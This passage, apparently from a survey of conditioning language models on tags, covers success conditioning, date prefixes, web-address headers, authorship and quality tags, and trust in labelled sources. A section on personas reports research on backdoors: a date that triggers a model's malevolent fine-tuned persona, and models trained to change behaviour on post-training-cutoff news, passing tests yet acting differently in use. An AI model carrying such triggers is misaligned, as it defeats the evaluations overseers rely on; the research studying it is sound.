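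If nothing is random, ε is zero and the model reaches any target that occurs in the data. With ten steps and ε = 0.001, the model falls short by at most 1.2 points out of 10 for a target that a tenth of the attempts reached. For a target that one attempt in a thousand reached, the limit is about 100 points, which guarantees nothing because the maximum score is 10. When no attempt reached the target, α is zero and the formula is undefined.

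Coverage also determines how much data a real model needs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a task in which an agent moves towards a goal, where it earns 1 point, through a surrounding ring, where it loses 1. The recorded agents wandered at random and usually spent longer in the ring than at the goal, so positive totals were rare or absent. Models trained on these totals never learned to achieve a positive score, although the task had no randomness. They did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal.

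*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model can't be relied on to combine the good beginning of one attempt with the good ending of another, and so exceed both. For any method that chooses actions from the current state and target alone, there is a task on which it misses the best possible score by at least half a point, even though the data contain every action in every state. The labels give only total scores, and two tasks with different rewards can produce the same labelled data. To solve this, Zhou and colleagues learn a simulator of the environment, generate new attempts in it, and train on the best of them, so that the data contain the better combinations before the user requests them.

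The same limit would apply to a human author who combined the best ideas of a hundred others. All of those ideas may be in the training collection, but a quality tag on a whole document does not show which of its ideas earned the tag.

### Success conditioning as cautious improvement

The gamble makes conditioning on a good result look reckless, but a 2026 analysis finds that it is very cautious if the definition of success matches what the user wants. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies the practice of imitating the actions that came before a success. Developers of language models do this when they generate many answers and train the model further on the correct ones. The new probability of an action is

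new probability = old probability × (success rate after that action / overall success rate)

Suppose an agent picks equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of picking them to 49.5% and 50.5%, which raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always taking the better action would give 50.5%, so conditioning achieves only 1% of the possible gain.

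Russo proves that at every decision, three quantities are equal: the relative gain from changing that decision, the size of the change in the agent's behaviour, and the variation in success rates among the actions it used to take. So exact success conditioning never makes the agent worse, and when it improves the agent only a little, the agent's behaviour hardly changes. The method does especially little to raise the probability of actions that were rare in the data.

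The result requires success to be a yes-or-no outcome that represents the real goal. A score can be converted into such an outcome by rescaling it to between 0 and 1 and using that number as the probability that the attempt counts as a success. In the gambling example, the safe action succeeds 40% of the time and the gamble 10%. An agent that started by choosing each half the time would choose the safe action 80% of the time after conditioning on success, and its average score would rise from −1.25 to 0.1. If only scores of 10 counted as successes, the agent would instead gamble every time.

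Raising the threshold for success can help up to a point. Russo gives an example with 100 actions whose rewards range from 0 to 1. One action averages 0.9 and usually gives a reward close to that. The other 99 are more volatile, averaging 0.5 but often giving nearly 0 or nearly 1. If success means a reward above 0.8, the good action succeeds 92% of the time and a typical volatile one 30%, so conditioning on success favours the good action. With a threshold of 0.99, the good action succeeds only 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile one 6%, so conditioning favours the worse actions.

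### What comes with a high quality tag

Writing a text involves no luck of this kind, because each token the model chooses is added to the text. But luck can affect the text's label. Suppose each forecast in a collection is tagged with how accurate it proved to be. Many of the most accurate would be bold guesses that happened to come true, so a model trained on them and asked for top accuracy would write bold guesses.

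Graders' mistakes have the same effect. Suppose one document in a thousand is excellent, and the grader gives 90% of these the top score. Another tenth of the documents are merely long and confident, and the grader mistakenly gives 2% of them the top score. Only 31% of the documents with the top score are then excellent. When asked for a top-scoring document, a model that has learned the collection perfectly will write something merely long and confident 69% of the time. This is like the mislabelled AI text that could explain a superb human document, except that here the quality tag is wrong instead of the author tag.

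Averaging several graders' scores would reduce their individual mistakes, much as Paster and colleagues' labels average out luck, but it would keep any preference for length that the graders share. No matter how accurate the graders are, averaging would not separate superhuman quality from AI authorship, because only AI documents have the superhuman tag in the authorship table.

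## Language models told that it is another year

Dates fall outside the training range more often than any other tag, because every request for next year's text uses a date the model has never seen. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to get research early this way, for example by asking a predictor for an Alignment Forum post from 2050. The predictor might forecast how the field could develop and write what somebody would then post. Or it might write a present-day post with a later date on it, which amounts to predicting a counterfactual present.

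### Forecast or present-day text

The training data are consistent with both responses. A predictor may assign a higher probability to somebody having just solved alignment than to a text from the future having got into the collection. But training collections span many years, and developers often continue training a model on newer text, so a later document isn't absurd. The response depends largely on whether the model has learned a firm end date for the collection.

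GPT-3.5 tended to write from the present, using "today" to mean the present even when explicitly instructed to write from a future date. Hubinger and colleagues also asked a related model, text-davinci-002, whether newspaper excerpts with various dates were authentic. It often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, even when nothing in the text indicated a particular year. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report on success in the midterm elections in years without any, and one on snowy weather in New York in July.

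They tentatively concluded that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction. But the model also accepted snow in July, so it doesn't use dates reliably, and its rejections are only weak evidence about how it treats the future in particular. *Conditioning Predictive Models* once included an example in which a future date seemed to improve an answer, but dropped it after further tests made the effect doubtful.

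They don't prefer one kind of prediction to the other. A present-day text can contain only what somebody could plausibly write now. A forecast can go further, but a later world probably has more AI authors. In the earlier example with invented numbers, raising the AI share of documents from 10% to 90% raises the odds that the author is an AI from 111:1 to 9,000:1. Adding a distant date to make superhuman quality more plausible therefore weakens the "human" tag, unless the predictor also expects human researchers to improve greatly.

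Hubinger and colleagues suggest two ways to get real forecasts. One is to use the true date tags described earlier, though the model may still assign some probability to a date being wrong. The other is to train the model in time order, so that every training step is a small forecast. But continuous data train the model only on short steps ahead, and data with long gaps provide few examples.

### A date prefix tested on later years

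To test date tags, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, further trained T5, a Google model that fills in blanks, on news from 2010 to 2018 with names and dates blanked out. One version was trained with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each text, and another on the same texts without the prefix. The third was a set of nine models, one for each year. The researchers then tested all three on 2019 and 2020, using the 2018 model from the set.

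A second test covered facts that change, such as which football club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for. The table gives F1 scores, which here measure how well the words of an answer match those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 | Facts, 2010–18 | Facts, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No date | 30.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| One model per year | 33.4 | 26.7 | 28.5 | 21.8 |
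| Date prefix | 32.1 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The prefix helped in both periods, but none of the versions predicted a fact that changed after 2018. The improvement on later facts came from answers that had stayed the same. When asked who chaired the US Federal Reserve in 2019, the version without dates named Janet Yellen, who had held the post for much of the training period. The version with the prefix named Jerome Powell, who took over in 2018. The prefix "year: 2019" therefore mainly led the model to give the latest answer in its training data. T5's original training used web text collected in April 2019, so that year was not entirely new to the model.

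The future prefix did affect the model's confidence. Dhingra and colleagues took questions the model had answered correctly for 2018 and moved the prefix forward a year at a time to 2029. The probability of the 2018 answer fell, and it fell faster for facts that had already changed during the 2010s. In a small set of 86 queries, uncertainty about location grew most for things that move often, such as the NBA All-Star Game. For landmarks such as the Space Needle, which do not move, it was nearly constant until 2022 but then rose too. The model had learned something about which facts tend to change, but it had not learned what they would change to.

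Predicting typical later text is easier than predicting events. On the news test, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 20% higher for the later years with the prefix, 23% higher without it and 71% higher for the yearly models. In *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*, Li and Flanigan (2024) trained models on dated texts to predict the texts of later periods, and these models did better than strong models that ignored time. However, *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that prediction worsens smoothly as the gap between training and test dates widens, and worsens more when models trained on older text predict newer text than the reverse.

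### Training in time order

An experiment in *Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026) suggests that the two remedies can work against each other. Zhao and Zhu generated records of 25,000 fictional people for the years 2000 to 2024, each beginning with the year, as in "In 2010, John Ivy Bi was born on…". A person's birthday stayed fixed, their university changed a few times, and their employer changed more often. They trained one small language model on each person's records in time order and another on the same records in random order.

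The time-ordered model answered well about the years it had just trained on and poorly about the others, even when the question named the year. The model trained in random order did well on all years. Zhao and Zhu explain the difference through the amount by which the year can reduce the loss:

lowest loss without the year − lowest loss with the year = I(value; year | person and attribute)

The right side is the information that the year gives about a fact, such as a person's employer, once the person is known. Suppose somebody has one employer until 2012 and another afterwards, with equally many records for each. If training presents the records in random order, the year determines which employer is correct and so provides 1 bit. If it presents them in time order, nearly all the records within a short stretch of training name the same employer, so the year provides almost no information.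 The translation models ignored their language tags for a similar reason, since something else already gave them the answer.

Zhao and Zhu got better results with a compromise, shuffling the older records and leaving only those from the most recent years in chronological order. The resulting model answered dated questions about the past and undated questions about the present, and it needed 16% to 44% fewer training steps to learn a new fact than a model trained on the same records fully shuffled. These tests covered memory and updating, so they don't show whether either order improves forecasts.

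Training order can also leave a trace in a model without any date tags. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that language models encode when they learned something during fine-tuning, and that models trained to report this were 80% accurate. But this trace only reflects the order of past data, and the user can't set it to a later date.

### Moving a model's weights through time

A model can also be adapted to a date by changing its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, trained copies of T5 on text from one year each and subtracted the original weights:

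time vector = weights after training on that year − original weights

Averaging the vectors for two years gave a better model for the years between them. On a task of classifying political affiliation, the models trained on 2015 and 2020 had average F1 scores (out of 1) of 0.69 and 0.70 for the years in between. The model made by averaging their vectors scored 0.78, and models trained on the right year scored 0.83. The chess model Allie mixes its tokens for weak and strong ratings in much the same way.

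To reach a later year, Nylund and colleagues start from a model trained on labelled examples from an old year and add the change in ordinary text since then:

new task vector ≈ a · old task vector + b · new text vector − c · old text vector

This usually improved performance, more so as the gap grew. But the researchers tried many values of a, b and c for each target year and reported the best, which inflates the result. The target year is also in the "future" only relative to the labelled examples. The new text vector requires text from that year, so the method cannot produce a model of a year from which no text exists.

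Nylund and colleagues also trained models on text from single months, and these models did relatively well on text from the same month in other years. Models can therefore learn about the seasons from dated news, although text-davinci-002 missed a seasonal clue in the report of July snow.

### Stating the date and using the right tense

A current model told that it is another year may state that date, write in the period's style, or get the period's content right, including what people did not know then. Prompts can control the stated date almost completely and, in the best recent models, much of the style. They control the content only partly for past dates, and nobody appears to have shown that a future date alone makes a model forecast events.

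Even the first sense covers two things, the year that a model states and the year that its verbs imply. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Given "In 1960 there", a model continues with "was", but given a late enough year it prefers "is" or "will". The first year at which it prefers the present or future tense is its implied current year. In 13 models without instruction training, this was within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average.

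The researchers then fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on examples with the year in the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) and gave it 351 different current years, from 1900 to 2250. It stated the given year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. The year its tenses implied stayed between 2019 and 2030, whatever year it was given. A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, stated the right year every time and used matching tenses 53.3% of the time. All the other models tested used matching tenses less than 40% of the time.

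Moving every year in the fine-tuning data by a fixed amount had an uneven effect:

| Target year | Year stated | Year implied by the verbs |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2020 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 |
| 2029 | 2030 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2040 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2050 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2022 |

Verb tenses matched the stated year when it was a few decades ahead, but not when it was a few decades back or two centuries ahead. Van Adrichem and colleagues explain that a model learns which tense goes with which year from its original training text, but learns to state the current year only in later instruction training. This fits the observation that GPT-3.5 kept using "today" for the present. A model with true date tags throughout its original training might behave differently, because "In 2016 there will be" would follow a 2014 tag and "In 2016 there was" would follow a 2018 tag.

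### Writing in the style of a period

Small changes in the date a model is given may have no visible effect on its style. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), a model wrote chapters of fiction, some with instructions to write as if in a particular year from 2005 to 2016. The dated chapters scored 0.580 for similarity to one another, and the undated chapters scored 0.581. However, prose changes little in 11 years, and the human texts used for comparison also varied little over time.

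Older periods are a clearer test. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that giving a model examples of period prose did not make it write in period style. Models have since improved greatly. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930, each with a context such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. One automatic judge estimated the date of each answer from its style, and another judged whether it read like authentic human writing of the time. A third score measured how well the answers to writing tasks suited their context. All scores run from 0 to 100, but a real period text would average only 90 on the writing tasks.

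| Model | Match to date | Human authenticity | Writing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | 11.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 98.9 | 88.4 | 53.8 |
| Talkie-1930, with instruction training | 87.7 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.3 | 23.7 | 71.4 |

GPT-6 Astra matched the date almost perfectly but still did not sound like a human of the period. Underwood and colleagues found that it exaggerates the differences from modern prose, with misplaced "thees" and "thous" and overly pious women. For authorship tags, this is a warning that a model can follow the date in a request while the request for a human author has much less effect. This happened even though the pairing of a human author with the date 1884 isn't new, since humans wrote practically everything published that year.

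Talkie-1930 was trained only on text from before 1931, yet its style was on average 12.6 years too late. Restricting the training data to a long period does not teach a model to tell the decades within that period apart. Fine-tuning made GPT-4.1's writing much more authentic but lowered its score on filling gaps in period texts from 65.6 to 38.9.

The context also affects what models write. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong contexts, its score fell from 68.0 to 54.3 on writing tasks and from 93.1 to 85.9 on knowledge and inference.

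### Getting a period's content right

A model told that it is an earlier year has to leave out what it knows about later events. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with forecasting questions and nine models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some questions were resolved before any model's training ended, so the models had probably seen the answers. Others were resolved after all of the models' training ended. If the instruction worked, the models should do equally well on both sets.

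It removed 48% of the difference between the two sets. It removed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, where events get much more coverage. The later questions could have been harder, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. They used the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower is better. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data included that period, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose data did not, scored 0.204. On questions new to both, GPT-5.1 scored slightly better.

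Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem. Among models trained to reason, 98.8% of explanations contained no later facts, but the remaining gap was larger than for the other models (0.097 against 0.067). A reader of the explanations could easily conclude that the stated date had worked.

Choosing the training data by date is more effective than telling a model that it is another year. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. The model assigned lower probability to descriptions of events after 1913, while a modern model showed no such marked change. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a similar model for classical Chinese. But collections of old text can include newer text by mistake. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie-1930, for example, correctly identified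 the US president of 1936.

In *DatedGPT* (2026), Yan, Tang and colleagues trained twelve models, each on data up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. The user selects a date by selecting a model, so the model isn't given a date tag that it could ignore. The 2024 model made up a wrong answer when asked about Claude Code, which was released in February 2025. *TiMoE* (2025) instead uses a single system with separate components for different periods, and excludes those for periods later than the date of the question. Neither design has a model or component for a future year.

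Ordinary models also have internal components that process dates. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) identified attention heads (small parts of the network) that help select the fact that was true at a given time. Disabling them led to answers from the wrong period but left knowledge of unchanging facts intact. A date in a prompt can therefore select among facts that the model has learned, as Dhingra and colleagues' prefix did for 2010 to 2018, but the model has learned no such facts for a future year.

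### A year that changes the persona

Telling a model the year can also change who seems to be speaking. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals that the Terminator, a film robot, has in the second film of its series. They then told the model that the year was 1984, which had not appeared in the fine-tuning data. The model adopted the Terminator's malevolent goals from the first film, which came out that year.

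The fine-tuning data didn't include the year 1984, but the original training data must have included plenty about that year and the film. The model combined a persona from one stage of training with a date from another, and followed a pattern that no fine-tuning example had shown. An authorship tag could likewise bring in associations from earlier training that the developers never tagged or checked.

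Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, found that classifiers reading a model's activations could distinguish past from future events with 90% accuracy. They also trained models to behave differently when given news headlines from after their training data ended. Such a model could pass every test on older text and still change its behaviour once in use. A user who adds a future date to get better research might trigger this change by accident.

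Content can also affect the date a model assumes. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species, without telling it the year. The model began to behave as if it were the 19th century on unrelated subjects, for instance by citing the electric telegraph as a major recent invention.

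## Source headers that disagree with the text below them

Outdated bird names led a model to respond as if it were in the 19th century, although nobody had given it a date. The content of a text can therefore supply the same kind of information as a header, and the two can disagree. For example, a page with an encyclopedia's address may read like a forum rant, or a document tagged "human" may read like an AI wrote it. What the model learned about headers in training determines whether its continuation follows the header or the text.

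### Web addresses before the text

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put each web page's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. They computed the loss only on the text. For the last 10%, they left out the domains so that the model would also work without them. They call this method MeCo, for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". After 160 billion tokens, a MeCo model with 1.6 billion parameters matched the average test score of a standard model trained on 240 billion.

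The training data needed to include some documents without addresses. When every document had one, the model came to depend on the header, and it averaged 50.3 on tests without addresses, compared with 55.7 after standard training. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it scored 37.2, compared with 64.8 after standard training.

Users can give a MeCo-trained model a web address that doesn't exist. Gao and colleagues made up addresses to suit their ten tests, such as www.factquizmaster.com, without trying alternatives. These raised the MeCo model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2 but hardly changed the standard model's (55.7 to 55.8). The effect was small and uneven, and the score on easy science questions fell by 1.5 points. An invented address is an out-of-range value, but its words are familiar, and the model can presumably use "fact" and "quiz"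 to predict what sort of page would follow.

Real addresses made a bigger difference when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Address | Easy science | Hard science | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

On CommonsenseQA, the score was 7.3 points higher with the address of a trivia site than with that of a forum known for offensive posts. The trivia address raised the score by 6.2 points, and the forum address lowered it by 1.1, which could be chance in a test of 1,000 questions. The paper's introduction attributes the gain of about 6 points to an invented quiz address, but the results list it under factmonster.com, a real site.

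A header can have a larger effect when the model isn't answering a question. Gao and colleagues had their models write 4,096 passages from scratch and scored them with a classifier for toxic comments. With the Wikipedia address, the MeCo model's passages were several times less toxic than those of the standard model without an address. The address also reduced toxicity in the standard model, though by less. That model had probably learned something about web addresses from ordinary text.

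To find out what models learn from the headers, Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the same one for all pages from a site. The average score was again 56.7. Short topic descriptions written by another model worked about as well (56.6), but keeping only the ending of the address, such as "org", worked less well. The faster training therefore seems to come from learning which documents belong together, regardless of what the headers mean.

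Steering with an invented address must work differently from steering with random strings, because a new random string has no meaning and belongs to no group. Developers who encoded author types as random strings could still request the types in the training data, and might get new combinations of them. They could not request a type that never occurred in training, whereas a readable tag for that type would at least give the model something to interpret.

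Later experiments also found that addresses speed up training, but the benefit depended on how the researchers used them. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce MeCo's advantage with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and different data and tests. Their MeCo and standard models both averaged 46.7 with five worked examples in the prompt. Mixing documents with and without addresses throughout training raised the average to 47.8. Adding a rounded quality score to the address lowered it to 46.1, a drop they attribute to conflicting signals. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues combined addresses with finer scores. The model learned faster at first but ended up level with one trained without headers. An authorship tag might likewise lose some of its effect in a header with many fields.

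Measuring a network's attention to its header would not reveal this loss. In the *Beyond URLs* models, much of the attention went to the opening "https://", which carries no information about the document. Training with that opening alone brought no benefit.

### Less practice at inferring the source

Headers can also make a model worse at working out the source when no header identifies it. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, each document came from one of 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. Half of the training documents had a header that revealed some or all of these choices, and the rest had a blank one. The researchers then gave the models the beginning of a document with a blank header. The table shows the percentage of continuations that made the whole document grammatical.

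| Choices revealed in training headers | First 5 tokens given | First 10 | First 25 | First 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| One | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| Three | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
| All five | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

Headers that revealed three or more choices made the models almost useless on the five-token prompts. With 10 tokens, complete headers still lowered the score by 9 points. With 25 or 50 tokens, headers that revealed one or three choices improved the score modestly, while complete headers made little difference.

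The likely reason is that a model trained without headers has to learn to infer the source of a text as well as how each source continues. A header that names the source makes the continuations easier to learn, but then only documents without a header train the model to infer the source. Classifiers trained on the models' activations support this account. After five tokens of text, they identified the grammar no better than chance for models trained with three or five choices in the header. By 50 to 100 tokens, the gap between these models and the one trained without headers had mostly closed.

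The experiment didn't include wrong headers. Still, a wrong header should be hardest to override at the beginning of a document, because a model that cannot infer the source from a short text has little evidence that the header is wrong.

Full-scale training now includes headers. The model in *Step 3.5 Flash* trained on 17.2 trillion tokens, and its loss included the headers for less than a quarter of them. Its developers assumed that it had learned to use headers by then. The header fields they list do not include author type or quality. They sorted web documents into five quality tiers, but used the tiers to discard the bottom two. This kind of filtering could weaken an authorship tag.

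### How long a header can outweigh the text

Suppose a header makes a human author more likely by 6 units of log-odds, and each token of the text counts against it by 0.05. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 6 units mean odds of about 403 to 1. After n tokens, the log-odds of a human author are

6 − 0.05 · n

After 60 tokens, 3 units remain, and a human author is still favoured by 20 to 1. After 120 tokens, about a paragraph, a human and an AI author are equally likely. After 200 tokens, the odds are 55 to 1 for an AI.

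A rate of 0.05 per token is plausible for texts with distinct styles. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues trained classifiers on a model's activations to identify which of 13 *Guardian* writers had written an article. Classifiers that used the model's later layers were always right, from at most the first 100 tokens. At 0.05 per token, 100 tokens would give odds of 148 to 1 between two authors. The journalists' usual subjects may have helped, however, and telling humans from AI systems could be harder. The amount of evidence also varies from token to token. A phrase such as "as an AI language model" could be worth several units, while a tenth sentence in the same style may add little to the first nine.

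The header's strength depends on the tag error rate. If humans wrote half of the documents and all of these carry the human tag, the header's log-odds equal the logarithm of one divided by the share of AI documents tagged "human":

| AI documents tagged "human" | Log-odds from the header | Tokens until the authors are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 92 |
| 0.25% | 6.0 | 120 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 184 |
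| 0.0001% | 13.8 | 276 |
| None | No limit | Never |

Making the tags ten times as accurate extends their influence by only 46 tokens, so a page of text can still outweigh a header that is almost always right.

A tag that is always right should override any evidence in the text about who wrote it. If an ideal predictor knows that no AI document carries the human tag, then on seeing that tag it gives an AI author a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any amount of evidence. However much the text resembles an AI's, the predictor must conclude that a human wrote it and continue as a human who writes like that would. The continuation may therefore still sound like an AI's, even though the predictor attributes the text to a human.

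Training data can't prove that a tag is always right. Suppose a predictor initially considers every error rate equally likely. After seeing N AI documents, all correctly tagged, it estimates the chance that the next one carries a human tag at 1 / (N + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. With a billion such documents, the header provides 20.7 units of evidence, which 414 tokens of contrary text can cancel. A predictor that initially gave some probability to the tag always being right would need more contrary text to override it.

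These numbers apply to text that a user supplies. When an ideal predictor writes the text, its words fit its current estimate of the author, so the text usually agrees with the header. Real networks can drift, as the translation models did when they switched to English near the end of a sentence. With "human, superhuman quality", the tags conflict before any text is written, because the quality tag is evidence of an AI author.

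### Annotations placed on the wrong answer

The published test closest to a deliberately wrong authorship tag uses multiple-choice questions. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA. In the training questions, the note "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others. When Jia and Wu moved the 5 to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Models fine-tuned without the notes chose it 12% to 16% of the time.

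Without any notes, the models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly on average, so a test without notes would have missed the problem. Telling the models to ignore the notes made almost no difference. The notes also worked when Jia and Wu replaced "Reward" with the made-up word "Florp" throughout training and testing. As with the random strings in MeCo, the model learned what the marker meant from the examples that contained it.

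Changing the wording after training weakened the effect. A Qwen model trained with "Reward" followed a misplaced "Florp" note 81% of the time, a "Temperature" note 55% and a "Cost" note 23%.

Models followed wrong notes more often when the notes in training had been more reliable. On a set of science questions, a model trained with notes that were right half the time followed a wrong note in 5% of cases, compared with 95% for a model trained with notes that were always right. On mathematics questions, the models went from mostly ignoring the notes to mostly following them when the training notes were right about 86% to 94% of the time. Their accuracy without notes fell from 81–87% after training with half-reliable notes to 32–41% after training with perfect ones. This resembles the grammar study, where models given the source had less practice at inferring it, but Jia and Wu don't offer a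 causal explanation.

Here the tag overrode the input, the opposite of what happened in Gu and colleagues' translation models. In both cases, two rules fitted the training data equally well, and the network may have learned the easier one. Jia and Wu suggest this for their own result, and reading a 5 is certainly easier than working out a sum, but they didn't measure which rule was simpler.

An authorship tag is a much weaker hint than a note on the right answer, because it determines almost none of the document's words. We therefore can't assume the near-perfect figures would hold for pretraining headers. But they do show that correct training labels can make a tag influential enough to override what a model knows.

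### Named authors and buggy code

In code, researchers can measure quality by running or analysing the program. Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, studied GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes programmers' code. They asked it for a database function and checked whether the result was open to SQL injection, an attack in which a user's input contains hidden database commands. Then they changed one thing in the file at a time:

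| Change to the file | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Author given as Andrey Petrov | 4 of 25 |
| Author given as Hammond Pearce | 11 of 24 |
| Tabs instead of spaces | 9 of 25 |
| Comment asks for "a secure manner" | 10 of 25 |
| Secure database function added above | 0 of 18 |
| Vulnerable database function added above | 17 of 18 |

Petrov is the lead author of a very popular Python library, and the researchers expected better code under that name. Pearce is the lead author of the study. The results are suggestive, but with about 25 programs per version, the difference between either name and the unchanged file could be due to chance. Replacing spaces with tabs, which has no bearing on security, changed the count by more than Petrov's name did.

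The code already in the file mattered far more than any name. One secure function removed the vulnerabilities entirely, and one vulnerable function brought them into nearly every program. No version combined a respected author with a vulnerable function, so the experiment didn't measure a direct conflict. The sizes of the separate effects still suggest that the function would have outweighed the name.

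*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) varied the person asking for the code instead of its author. A security checker found no systematic pattern among 16,117 programs that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote for users with different personas. A user's identity is a different attribute from a file's author, and training a model as an assistant should encourage it to write equally good code for everyone.

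*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's code model Codex, includes a direct conflict of this kind. The researchers put three solved problems before each new one, with solutions that were either correct or subtly wrong. Codex wrote worse code after the wrong solutions, and the gap grew with model size. In some prompts, a comment told Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs. This comment, a kind of quality tag, helped only a little.

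*Inverse Scaling* (2023) attributes the growing gap to better imitation. In the training data, buggy code tends to precede more buggy code, and larger models learn this pattern better, though they still write more correct code overall. Unfamiliar prompts could also lower quality, but the Codex researchers think this had little effect, since public code contains many similar bugs.

Models can also fail after buggy code for reasons other than imitation. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four models on finishing functions whose first half contained a potential bug. On one set of problems, their success rates fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3.1%, lower than when they wrote the whole function themselves. The models sometimes didn't react to the bug, and in other cases they may have recognized it but failed to work around it. A text can therefore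 override a request for quality by making good work harder to produce, even if the model interpreted the request correctly.

### Quality tokens for every sentence

The Codex researchers suggested labelling training code by quality and then requesting the "high quality" label. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested this on toxic text, personal information and code that breaks Python's style rules. A program scored each sentence or line of the training data. Segments that reached a threshold began with a "good" token, and the rest began with a "bad" one. Users could then request good text by starting with the "good" token.

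The researchers compared five training methods, and none of the others beat this one on both avoiding unwanted text and preserving general ability. Teaching these preferences from the start also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by correction. According to the thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences*, the tokens may have had a small drawback, because text without them became unfamiliar to the model. MeCo avoids this problem by ending training with plain text.

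A token before each sentence is less vulnerable to contradiction than a single header, because each token is based on its own score and adds new evidence about the sentence that follows. In the code experiments, the researchers blocked the "bad" token but let the model write a new "good" token before each line.

Repeating an authorship tag would not have the same effect on an ideal predictor. If the first tag on a document is wrong, every copy of the tag is wrong too, so the copies add nothing to the original 6 units. A real network could still benefit, because a repeated tag is always close to the words it is supposed to apply to.

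### Learning which tags to trust

Tags can also affect how much a model learns from a document. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions about famous people whose names they had replaced with random aliases. Other training documents stated who each alias stood for, and each statement began with one of two random strings. The statements agreed with the answers in the training questions when they began with the first string but not when they began with the second.

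The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, with no questions to show which were true. When they asked about these aliases, the model answered more in line with the statements that carried the reliable string than with those that carried the other, although both strings were meaningless before training. The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters. In one test, the model learned more from statements with a new string than from those with the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why.

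The experiments also varied how often the strings were right. When they were right 50% of the time, the model ignored them and relied on whether a statement agreed with the questions. At 95%, it absorbed false statements with the reliable string more than true statements with the unreliable one. So a string that was wrong 5% of the time outweighed the evidence against it in the rest of the training data. If a model learned in this way that human-tagged documents are reliable, a few mislabelled AI documents could have a disproportionate effect on what it learns.

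Models seem to respond much less well when a prompt merely states how reliable a source is. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave a Gemma and a Qwen model multiple-choice questions together with a predictor's answer and its stated accuracy. With four options, a predictor with 25% accuracy is no better than chance, and one with 0% accuracy is always wrong, yet both models moved towards the predictor's answer in both cases. They also moved further at a stated accuracy of 1% than at 5%.

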